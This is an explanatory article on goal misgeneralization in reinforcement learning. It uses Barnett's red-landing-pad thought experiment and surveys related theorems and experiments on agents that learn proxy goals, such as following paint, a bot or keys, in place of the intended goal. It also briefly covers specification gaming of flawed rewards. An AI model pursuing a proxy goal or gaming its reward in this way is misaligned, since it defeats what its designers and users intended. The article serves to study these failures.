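# Spurious correlation in reinforcement learning: the case of the red landing pad

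## The red landing pad

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brought more reward. A spurious correlation in this setting is a pattern that accompanied reward throughout training but did not cause it. A program can come to depend on such a pattern and perform well while the pattern holds, but when it stops holding, the program may keep all its skill and use it in the wrong place.

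Matthew Barnett published an illustration of this on 12 January 2020. A simulated spacecraft learns to land on a moon where every landing pad is red. On another moon, where the pad is blue and a crater is red, it lands safely in the crater. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. Barnett reports no trained agent, and when Rohin Shah summarised it ten days later in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, he wrote only that an agent "may learn" to steer by the red ground. The lander is therefore a thought experiment, and evidence that trained agents go wrong in this way has to come from other simulated worlds. It is still a good starting point because it has few parts, most of which exist as working code.

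### The standard lander

Barnett took his spacecraft from Lunar Lander, a small game in OpenAI's Gym library of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, still includes the game.

The agent is the program that controls the craft. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the craft itself, the ground and gravity. The front page of the library, Gymnasium's *An API standard for reinforcement learning*, shows how the two interact in a few lines of code that use this game. A reset puts the craft at the top of the screen and gives the agent its first observation, which is all the information it has about its situation. A policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then picks an action. (The sample code picks actions at random instead.) The environment advances by one step and provides a new observation, a reward, and a signal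 for whether the episode is over. An episode here is one flight, from the top of the screen to a landing, a crash or an exit at the side. The total reward over the flight is the return. Training means adjusting the policy over many flights to increase the return. Deployment is the use of the policy after training, when it normally no longer changes.

Gymnasium's official documentation for *Lunar Lander* lists four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. The observation consists of eight numbers, which give the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, its angle, its rate of turning, and whether each leg is touching the ground.

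For the reward it helps to go to the source code, *lunar_lander.py*, which Oleg Klimov created and others have since revised. At every step the program computes a score for the craft's present condition:

score = −100 × (distance from the pad) − 100 × (speed) − 100 × (tilt) + 10 for each leg on the ground

The reward for each step is the change in this score since the previous step, minus a fuel penalty (0.3 points for the main engine, 0.03 for a side engine). Over a flight, these changes add up to the difference between the final and starting scores, whatever route the craft took. The episode ends with −100 points if the craft crashes or drifts off the side of the screen, and with +100 if it comes to rest. In Gymnasium, a flight counts as a solution if its return is at least 200.

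The pad is always at coordinates (0,0), and the first two of the observation's eight numbers give the craft's position relative to it. The program also draws a picture for human viewers, in which two small yellow flags mark the pad on white ground under a black sky. None of the eight numbers represents a flag or a colour. An agent in the standard game finds the pad by steering the first two numbers to zero, so changing the colours in the picture would not affect its decisions.

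### Barnett's version

Barnett describes one modification to the game. The pad is always red during training, and the agent's observation includes its colour. Two flags still determine which patch of ground counts as a pad, and the agent still earns its reward for landing there.

The published code would need more changes than that. The observation has to include the flags as well as the paint, or the agent could not follow the flags. The pad also has to move from flight to flight, and positions must no longer be measured from it. Otherwise, flying to (0,0) is an easier solution than following either the flags or the paint. The reward has to change too. In Barnett's story, it depends on landing between the flags, wherever they are, but the standard game gives its 100-point landing bonus for coming to rest anywhere. The pad affects the reward only through the distance term, which is measured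 from (0,0). Distances are in units of half a screen's width, so a soft landing 0.6 units to the side of the pad, at the same height, loses only 60 points and keeps the bonus.

The designers' intended goal is for the agent to land on the ground between the flags, and they reward it for doing this. Red paint is a proxy feature. The agent can observe it, and it was present at every rewarded landing, but it did not affect the reward. An agent could learn to aim for either the ground between the flags or the red paint.

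Barnett supposes that the agent has learned to identify the landing pad by its red paint, and he sketches the resulting policy as a loop with three branches. On each pass, the policy locates the red ground and sets two thrusters accordingly.

| Where the red ground lies | Left thruster | Right thruster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% | The craft drifts left |
| To the right | 50% | 45% | The craft drifts right |
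| Directly below | 35% | 35% | The craft sinks |

The numbers make sense as a description of flying. The slightly stronger thruster pushes the craft sideways towards the red patch, and total thrust drops only once the patch is underneath, so the craft stays up until it has somewhere red to land. The numbers would not work in the actual game, where the engines cannot fire below half power. Even in the version with adjustable throttles, a single number controls both side engines, so the two never fire together. A real policy would also be a neural network, with no written-out branches. Barnett offers the loop as a description of how such an agent behaves. He also chose such a simple form to show that an agent can fail like this without searching internally for plans, though whether he succeeded is disputed.

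On the deployment flight, suppose the red crater lies to the left of the craft and the blue pad, with its flags, lies to the right. The first branch applies, and the craft drifts left, away from the pad. Over the crater, the third branch applies, the thrust drops, and the craft settles. Nothing malfunctions. The policy locates the red ground correctly and flies to it with the same control as on every training flight. The flags have no influence because no branch of the policy depends on them. The training flights never revealed this omission because the flags and the red paint were always in the same place.

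Barnett wrote that this "could end catastrophically", and later added a note for readers who found the word too strong, since a craft that lands intact in a crater has not crashed. He suggested they instead imagine a lunar vehicle that veers off into the red crater when it could have stayed where it was, confused, and waited for instructions. I think most readers would agree that the revised example is better, because it compares the competent failure with doing nothing. A vehicle that stops when it meets something unfamiliar is useless for the moment, but it avoids the harm it could do by driving skilfully towards the wrong place.

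### A correct reward and a wrong landing

The lander's reward is correct, but the agent still learns an unintended goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such cases from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Many well-known failures in reinforcement learning come from flawed rewards that favor something other than what the designers intended.

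A simple way to tell them apart is to apply the reward rule from training to the deployment flight. Suppose the designers have made the repairs above, so that distance is measured from the flagged pad and only a craft that comes to rest between the flags gets the 100-point bonus. Suppose also that the pad is half a unit to the right of centre and the crater half a unit to the left, at equal heights. A landing in the crater misses the bonus and loses another 100 points because it ends one unit from the pad. It therefore scores 200 points less than an equally smooth landing on the pad, and 200 points is the total score Gymnasium requires for a successful flight. The rule rates the flight as bad, and the designers would too.

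Suppose instead that the designers had carelessly rewarded the agent for coming to rest on red ground, measuring distance from the nearest red patch. In training, this rule gives exactly the same scores as the correct one. The agent could also make the same deployment flight, with identical thrusts, but landing in the crater would now earn the maximum score, and the fault would be in the reward.

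Perhaps designers who cared about flags should have included some blue pads in training, but that criticism applies to the training situations rather than the reward rule. A correct rule can penalise a landing on unflagged red ground only if the agent encounters such ground while it is still learning.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit a set of coloured spheres in a particular order, which changes at random from episode to episode. A correct visit earns positive reward and an incorrect one negative reward. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns that following the bot works. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, and its score fell further and further below zero.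 The reward rule was the same in training and test. The agent also received its past reward as part of its observation, so unlike Barnett's lander, it had information throughout that something was wrong. According to DeepMind (2022), the example came out of earlier work on how agents learn from one another, not from an attempt to build a failure.

When the researchers flipped the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, in which an agent can no longer do anything useful after its circumstances change. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized still acts competently after such a change, but towards a goal other than the intended one. In the sphere world, this second kind of failure scored worse. An agent that stands still or moves at random there usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that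 follows the anti-expert ends with a heavily negative total.

The lander could fail in either way. The standard game has optional wind of adjustable strength, and a craft trained in still air might well crash in a strong wind. That would be a capability failure, unrelated to the colour of the ground.

### How the failure got its name

Paul Christiano drew this distinction in February 2018, before the lander example, when he wrote about how to keep machine-learning systems from failing badly even in the worst case. He called the two kinds of failure benign and malign. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it meets a new situation it does not know how to handle. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano thought malign failures were more dangerous but less likely, and possibly avoidable even in the worst case. He admitted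 that the line between the two is not always clear. For example, a system that guesses slightly wrong about what a person wants, and then searches hard for the best way to provide it, has made an ordinary error with malign results.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) drew this division as two axes of robustness, roughly capabilities and alignment. Robustness is usually treated as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. A lander that crashes in unfamiliar wind fails on the first axis, while the red-seeking lander fails only on the second. A single scale hides the fact that making a system's skills more robust can make matters worse if its goal is not equally robust. Mikulik offered the picture as an intuition and conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either axis.

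Much of the writing at the time concerned "mesa-optimisers", learned systems that themselves search for plans that score well on some internal objective. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that the worry should not depend on whether a system performs such a search. He preferred the term "malign generalization", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk, though a commenter traced it back to Christiano. It covers any system that, once deployed, does something so bad that its makers would rather it had failed completely. When readers asked for a realistic example, Barnett said there was about a 50% chance he would write one up. He published the lander example within a month.

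The term "goal misgeneralization" became established in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented it and capability failure as two ways to fail outside the training conditions, and illustrated both with an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. Shah and colleagues then extended the term to all kinds of learning systems and added the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The lander, for example, must still be able to land on a blue pad. Barnett's story assumes it can, since nothing about the craft or the gravity has changed, but someone would have to check whether a trained network still had that ability.

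## What the reward leaves undecided

On every training flight, the red ground and the ground between the flags are the same patch. A policy that flies to red ground can therefore fire the same engines at the same moments as one that flies to flagged ground, land in the same place and collect the same return. Training that compares policies by their returns cannot distinguish the two, however accurate the reward is. More flights of the same kind would not help, because each would add the same amount to both scores.

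### Four kinds of ground

Ground can be painted or unpainted, and with or without flags, so there are four kinds of ground. In *malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett's post on the lander, the flags alone determine where the craft should land. The table shows how four policies would treat each kind of ground.

| Patch of ground | In training? | Correct response | Red policy | Flag policy | "Both" policy | "Either" policy |
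|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with flags | Yes: every pad | Land | Land | Land | Land | Land |
| Not red, no flags | Yes: all other ground | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Red, no flags | No: the crater | Avoid | Land | Avoid | Avoid | Land |
| Not red, with flags | No: the blue pad | Land | Avoid | Land | Avoid | Land |

All four policies respond correctly to the two kinds of ground that occur in training. They are the only rules based on paint and flags that do, because such a rule can treat each of the two kinds absent from training in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules.

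The deployment flight contains both missing kinds at once. The "both" policy has nowhere to land. It might hover, like Barnett's confused vehicle waiting for instructions, or it might crash, and its training record gives no basis for predicting which. The "either" policy has two acceptable spots and might take the nearer one.

More features make the problem much worse. Suppose every training pad was also level and all other ground sloped. Three features give eight kinds of ground, and training still contains only two of them. Rules can differ on whether to land on each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules have identical training returns. A camera image contains far more than three features.

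Shah and colleagues describe the same problem for learning systems in general. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to score well on the training data. A system can misgeneralize whenever two sets of parameter values both score well on that data but lead to different behaviour in other situations. Which set training finds depends on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

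*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models that handle more than text, considers two policies that behave identically and perfectly in training but differ on one kind of input that training lacks. Their average rewards at deployment differ by the frequency of that input multiplied by the difference in reward each time it occurs. If one flight in five involved a red crater and a blue pad, and landing in the crater scored 200 points less than landing on the pad, the red policy would average 40 points less than the flag policy, even though both scored the same in training.

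### When the coincidence has exceptions

Barnett's training flights have no exceptions, but a real training set might well contain a few blue pads. The red policy would then lose some return, so the reward would favour the flag policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out when such exceptions are too rare to rule out the proxy goal.

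They call each layout of the environment a level. For the lander, a level would fix the terrain, the position of the pad and all the colours. They assume the policy can observe which level it is in. They represent each goal as a reward function, so the intended goal rewards reaching flagged ground and the proxy goal rewards reaching red ground. Rewards count for less the later they arrive.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. On such a level, an agent that pursues red ground optimally also earns the best possible return under the intended goal, so training there gives it no reason to change. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. If C is zero, every level is one or the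 other. If C is larger, some levels are neither, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall short there, but never by more than C.

The definitions depend on how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal, not on whether red paint and flags appear together. Suppose a level has two flagged pads, one red and one blue, equally easy to reach. Although one flagged pad isn't red, an agent that always picks the red pad still earns full reward, so the level is non-distinguishing and training on it cannot correct the agent. A level with a blue pad and a red crater is distinguishing, because the proxy goal leads the agent to the crater.

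Suppose a level has a blue pad and no red ground. If the proxy goal rewards only reaching red ground, every policy earns zero under it, including one that crashes immediately. Every policy is therefore optimal under the proxy goal, and because some do badly under the intended goal, the level counts as distinguishing. A particular red-seeking agent might still land on the blue pad by luck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by using the fuller name "possibly proxy distinguishing".

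The paper then describes the change between training and deployment with two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and beta (β) is the larger share at deployment. The rest are non-distinguishing. In Barnett's story α is 0, and β is 1 if every deployment flight resembles the one he describes. The paper mainly considers cases near these extremes.

### Theorem 1

Training rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume only that it finds some policy whose average training return is within a small margin, epsilon (ε), of the best. They scale returns from 0 to 1. They prove in Theorem 1 that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within this margin pursues the proxy goal optimally at deployment and falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than β × C.

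Suppose the flag policy earns 1 on every flight, while the red policy earns 1 in non-distinguishing situations and 0 in distinguishing ones. Suppose also that distinguishing situations make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Flag policy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red policy | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10 |

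If training is accurate only to within 0.02, it may end with either policy, because the red policy is only 0.01 below the best score in training. At deployment, the red policy is 0.90 below that score.

The proof follows the same steps as the table. It constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than C. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, this policy loses at most α in training, which is within the margin whenever α is no larger than ε. At deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels and nothing on the rest, so its total loss is more than β × C. In the example, C can be any number below 1. Setting it at 0.9 guarantees a loss of more than 0.81, and the actual loss is 0.90.

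Scoring every wrong landing 0 is a harsh assumption. A reasonable reward rule might give 0.5 to a craft that settles gently in a crater, because it has avoided a crash. The red policy would then average 0.995 in training and 0.55 at deployment, so its failure would lose less reward but be harder to notice in training. Even if 3% of training situations were distinguishing, the red policy would average 0.985 in training and stay within the 0.02 margin. The condition that α be no larger than ε is therefore sufficient for a proxy-seeking policy to stay within the margin, but not necessary.

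A small lack of skill can even make a flag policy score lower in training than the red policy. Suppose a flag policy crashes on 2% of flights, both in training and at deployment, and earns 0 for each crash. It averages 0.98 in both. The skilled red policy averages 0.99 in training, so anyone choosing between the two by training score would pick the red policy, which averages 0.10 at deployment.

None of this makes the red policy likely. Theorem 1 establishes that such a policy exists within the margin, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modelling inductive bias. Many other policies lie within the same margin. One of them could land perfectly on every red pad and switch off its engines at the sight of a blue one, which would be a capability failure. Another could follow the flags. The theorem would remain true even if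 every learner anyone ever built chose the flags. (The same paper also proves that training on whichever levels expose a policy's largest losses closes the gap, and measures how rare distinguishing levels must be before trained agents fail.)

Trained agents sometimes learn a proxy goal even though their training contained evidence against it. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters are present and on apples once the monsters are gone. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. By the end of the first 25 steps, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters,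 but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

The agent had received points for apples in training and never for a shield, so training had given it the information it needed, but favouring shields had lowered its score very little in such short episodes. It still gave apples some weight, collecting somewhat fewer shields and more apples than an agent that valued only shields would have. A trained lander might likewise give some weight to both the paint and the flags, a possibility that the yes-or-no rules in the table leave out.

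### Why skill and a proxy are not enough

Theorem 1 also covers policies that fail through incompetence. Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions that training must meet for an agent to fail competently.

Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised sequences of actions that stop working when circumstances change. A lander trained on a single moon, with the same terrain and starting push every time, could succeed by repeating a fixed series of engine burns. On a different moon it would probably crash, and we would not describe it as pursuing red ground.

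The other condition is that some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that earns high reward in training must be acting in a way that suits the intended goal. Any other goal it appears to pursue must therefore also fit the intended goal, at least in training.

Designers can work to meet the first condition without addressing the second. They could vary the terrain, the wind and the position of the pad across millions of flights and train an excellent pilot. But if every pad was red, those flights would contain no evidence about whether to follow the paint or the flags. Langosco and colleagues ran most of their experiments in games that automatically generate new levels to teach general skills, and found that this kind of variety did not prevent goal misgeneralization.

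The two conditions are still not sufficient for failure. A lander that meets both can learn to follow the flags, and then the later separation of paint and flags does no harm. Langosco and colleagues also consider the conditions weak because almost every real task meets them. They argue that practical tasks need varied training and that complex environments contain many proxies. If they are right, the conditions do little to predict which agents will fail, and failure must depend mostly on inductive bias.

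A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Researchers in that field have long known that different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. The lander's designers know the reward exactly because they wrote it, but they still cannot tell from good training behaviour which goal the agent will appear to pursue on another moon.

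### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of the case where the correlation has no exceptions. The paper is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, and one of its examples closely resembles the lander. An agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every label is right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say, which corresponds to the red paint. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training set contains no such code.

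Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. This goal-environment ambiguity is a stricter requirement than having only non-distinguishing levels. Including the level with two flagged pads, one red and one blue, would end the ambiguity because a policy that lands on the blue pad is optimal for the intended goal but not for the proxy goal. Yet that level would not penalise an agent for preferring red. A 1% share of flights with red craters and blue pads would also end the ambiguity, whereas Theorem 1 can still hold with that share.

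Their result also requires at least one distribution of situations outside training in which every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does very badly under the intended goal. They set no figure for "very badly". A training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training may then produce one that pursues the proxy goal in the new situations.

The proof uses an agent that pursues the proxy goal optimally in every situation. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal during training, so the method may produce it. In the new situations the goals diverge, and the agent does very badly at the intended goal while still pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

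Most of the argument rests on the assumption that the method may produce any such agent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent when, as far as the developers can tell, it could return either agent. A critic could fairly reply that this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If designers knew that training reliably produced agents that seek flags rather than paint, the method would not be indifferent and the result would not apply. But this dependence also makes the result useful, because it identifies what designers would have to change. They can add situations that separate the goals, or learn enough about which goals training tends to produce to rule out the bad agent.

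The formal agents are also more capable than any real lander. They perform optimally in every training distribution and can switch to a suitable policy whenever the distribution changes, while Barnett's craft keeps the policy it had at the end of training. The "impossibility" in the title is that of guaranteeing a good agent with an indifferent method. Friedl and colleagues prove this but leave open how often such a method would produce a good agent.

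Actual learners do not seem to choose at random when the reward does not settle the choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, or two such objects in successive stages of training. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The training reward did not determine which one the agent should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

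## Why one feature is learned rather than another

When the red policy and the flag policy earn the same return, which one is learned depends on something other than the reward, called the learner's inductive bias. Even a policy with only two adjustable numbers has an inductive bias, and it is easy to calculate.

### The same signal through two inputs

Suppose the craft only has to choose between flying left and flying right. Let s be +1 if the pad lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left. The policy receives this signal through two inputs: the red paint supplies a × s and the flags supply b × s, where a and b are the strengths of the inputs. The policy multiplies the red input by a weight r and the flag input by a weight f, and adds the results:

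score = r × a × s + f × b × s

It then flies right with probability σ(score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, and larger scores give probabilities closer to 1. If flying towards the pad earns 1 and flying away earns 0, the expected return is the probability p of choosing the correct direction, which is the same for pads on either side:

p = σ(a × r + b × f)

Gradient ascent, the basic method of training, changes each weight in proportion to how fast the return rises with that weight. The rates are:

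- for the red weight r: p(1 − p) × a
- for the flag weight f: p(1 − p) × b

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so each step changes the weights in the ratio a to b. If both weights start at zero, they keep that ratio throughout training. An input's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its strength, so the contributions are in the ratio a² to b².

With a = 3 and b = 1, red has three times the weight of the flags and contributes nine times as much, or 90% of the total. If training continues until the craft flies the right way 99% of the time, and the red ground and the flags then appear on opposite sides, the flags cancel a ninth of red's contribution. The craft still flies to the red ground about 97.5% of the time.

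Longer training adds little to the weight on the flags. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the start and about 0.01 once p reaches 0.99, so both weights almost stop changing once the policy performs well, whichever input is responsible for that performance. This is an example of gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature uses up the learning signal that could have strengthened the others.

A feature can also be stronger because more inputs carry it. Nine identical red inputs of strength 1, each with its own weight, have the same effect as a single red input of strength 3. A patch of paint that covers nine times as many pixels as the flags would therefore also account for 90% of the decision.

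The 9 to 1 ratio holds only for plain gradient ascent. Most deep learning uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the two-input policy this cancels the difference between a and b, so both weights grow equally and the contributions are in the ratio 3 to 1, still in favor of red. After training to 99%, the craft would fly to the red ground about 91% of the time when the cues disagree. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a related difference in small neural networks that sort examples into two classes. Networks trained by plain gradient descent relied on one of two informative inputs, while those trained with Adam used both. Adam also did better than a standard form of gradient descent on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations. The inductive bias therefore depends on the training algorithm as well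 as the network.

The linear case is no guide to deep networks once the cues vary separately in training. In the two-input policy they never do, so no flight shows how to weigh one against the other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated training examples with two cues that were each usually right but sometimes disagreed. They made one cue stronger and compared the trained models with the statistically best use of both. Linear models were nearly unbiased, because a linear model can compensate for a weak input with a larger weight, and the disagreements provide evidence of how large that weight should be. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network rely too much on the stronger cue, and deeper networks did so more. In one set of runs, nonlinear networks relied too much on a cue that was right 85% of the time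 and 64 times as strong as another that was right 90% of the time. Exceptions that would correct a linear policy may therefore fail to correct a deep one.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents would follow colour or shape in mazes from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. They trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place in each maze. Then they put the agents in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so an agent could follow the colour or the shape from its training, but not both. Agents occasionally got stuck in a corner, but they went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the route to the gem ran through the line.

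This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but the agents did well if the designers wanted yellow objects. Either way, the result might suggest that agents prefer colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why this happened. They began with the original code and found that the game shrinks its image of each maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In large mazes this leaves an object only a few pixels, and sometimes none. The shrinking completely hid the red line in about 50% of the tests, but hid the gem in only about 20%.

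This weakens the original result but probably does not explain all of it. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. Both are visible 40% of the time, only the gem 40%, only the line 10%, and neither 10%. The agent would reach the gem first in about 65% of tests, well below 89%.

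Ramanauskas and Şimşek then used only 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours so that both stayed visible. A training run now took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained in the simplified mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They trained 100 agents this way, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but found their way through the mazes just as well.

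When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour cannot explain this change, since neither line was yellow.

The explanation they propose is that an agent has no single input for yellow. A digital image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue. Against a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

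| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. Suppose it uses the green channel. When it later has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it can't see the line in that channel, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. When it has to choose between the gem and a green line, both are visible and the line looks exactly as it did in training. If the agent goes to the line, it appears to prefer shape. An agent that uses the red channel would show the opposite pattern. Nothing in training favours either channel, so the choice can change with the random seed.

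To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and in a regression the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

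That leaves 44% unexplained, and some agents clearly do not fit the explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal, and then had them choose between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks identical to the training goal, so the agents should have chosen it. About half went to the gem instead, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

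In another experiment, researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. Someone who trained five or ten agents would probably not see either behaviour.

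The 89% figure describes Langosco and colleagues' agents, but it is weak evidence that agents in general prefer colour. The apparent preference depends on which colours the test uses, how the computer encodes them, and, to some extent, random variation between training runs. Brown and Young found that their own maze agents usually followed shape more than colour, though this varied with the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.

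### Simple, visible and frequent proxies

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often or sooner than the goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Most of the controlled evidence about what makes a feature easy to learn comes from image classifiers, which learn from labels and take no actions.

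In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several equally reliable cues. In one experiment, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them predicted the label. The researchers then separated the cues to see which one each network had learned. Three quite different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and the results varied little over ten random seeds. In photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, networks tended to rely on ethnicity most and age least.

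To measure how complex each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn it almost perfectly. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even their largest network, which had about 273,000, could not learn orientation that well. They argue that networks learn simple rules rather than complex ones because far more parameter settings produce simple rules, so training is more likely to end at one. As evidence, they took networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and trained them again on data where all the cues agreed. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks shifted towards colour. Networks that started with colour kept it even after large disturbances.

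A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly conjectured that training an agent tends to find the simplest goal that works, because more parameter settings produce a goal that fixes fewer parameters. The post reports no experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the number of solutions, and suggested comparing the gradients towards different rules early in training. The two-input policy supports the commenter to some extent. Following red and following flags are equally simple there, since each needs a single weight, but the policy learns to follow red because that weight grows faster. In a real network, a simple feature may well be both learned faster and produced by more parameter settings, and most experiments cannot separate the two effects.

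A network can also favour a feature because it takes up more of the image. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape predicted the correct label with some reliability. When the two colours were equally reliable, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this bias grew with the difference in size. When one shape was four times as large as the other, the network favoured it even if it was less reliable. In photographs of birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour helped the network identify birds on mismatched backgrounds.

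Texture often covers a whole object, which may be partly why networks rely on it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an experiment using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People classified the pictures almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

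Frequency matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks whose training examples fall into groups, some much larger than others. Features of the large groups are learned faster and still have more influence when training is complete. In the simplest case, where the groups differ in unrelated directions, the weight on a group's feature is

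weight = (share × strength) / (spread + share × strength²)

Share is the fraction of examples in the group, and spread is the average variance within groups. If strength and spread are both 1, a group with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, while a group with 5% gets 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. If spread were 0, both weights would be 1, so frequency matters only when examples vary within groups, as they do in almost any real data.

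This result is compatible with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased with respect to signal strength. A larger weight can make up for a weak signal, but rare examples contribute less to the average error, so they influence even the best linear fit less. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in two nonlinear networks, though their proofs cover only linear ones.

Langosco and colleagues have a reinforcement-learning example in which the proxy is a step on the way to the goal. In Keys and Chests, an environment Barnett had suggested in 2019, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and it needs keys to open them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up another key was nearly always useful. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys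 were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward. Every opened chest requires an earlier key, so an agent meets the proxy sooner than the goal and at least as often. (An agent's own habits can also make a feature more frequent.)

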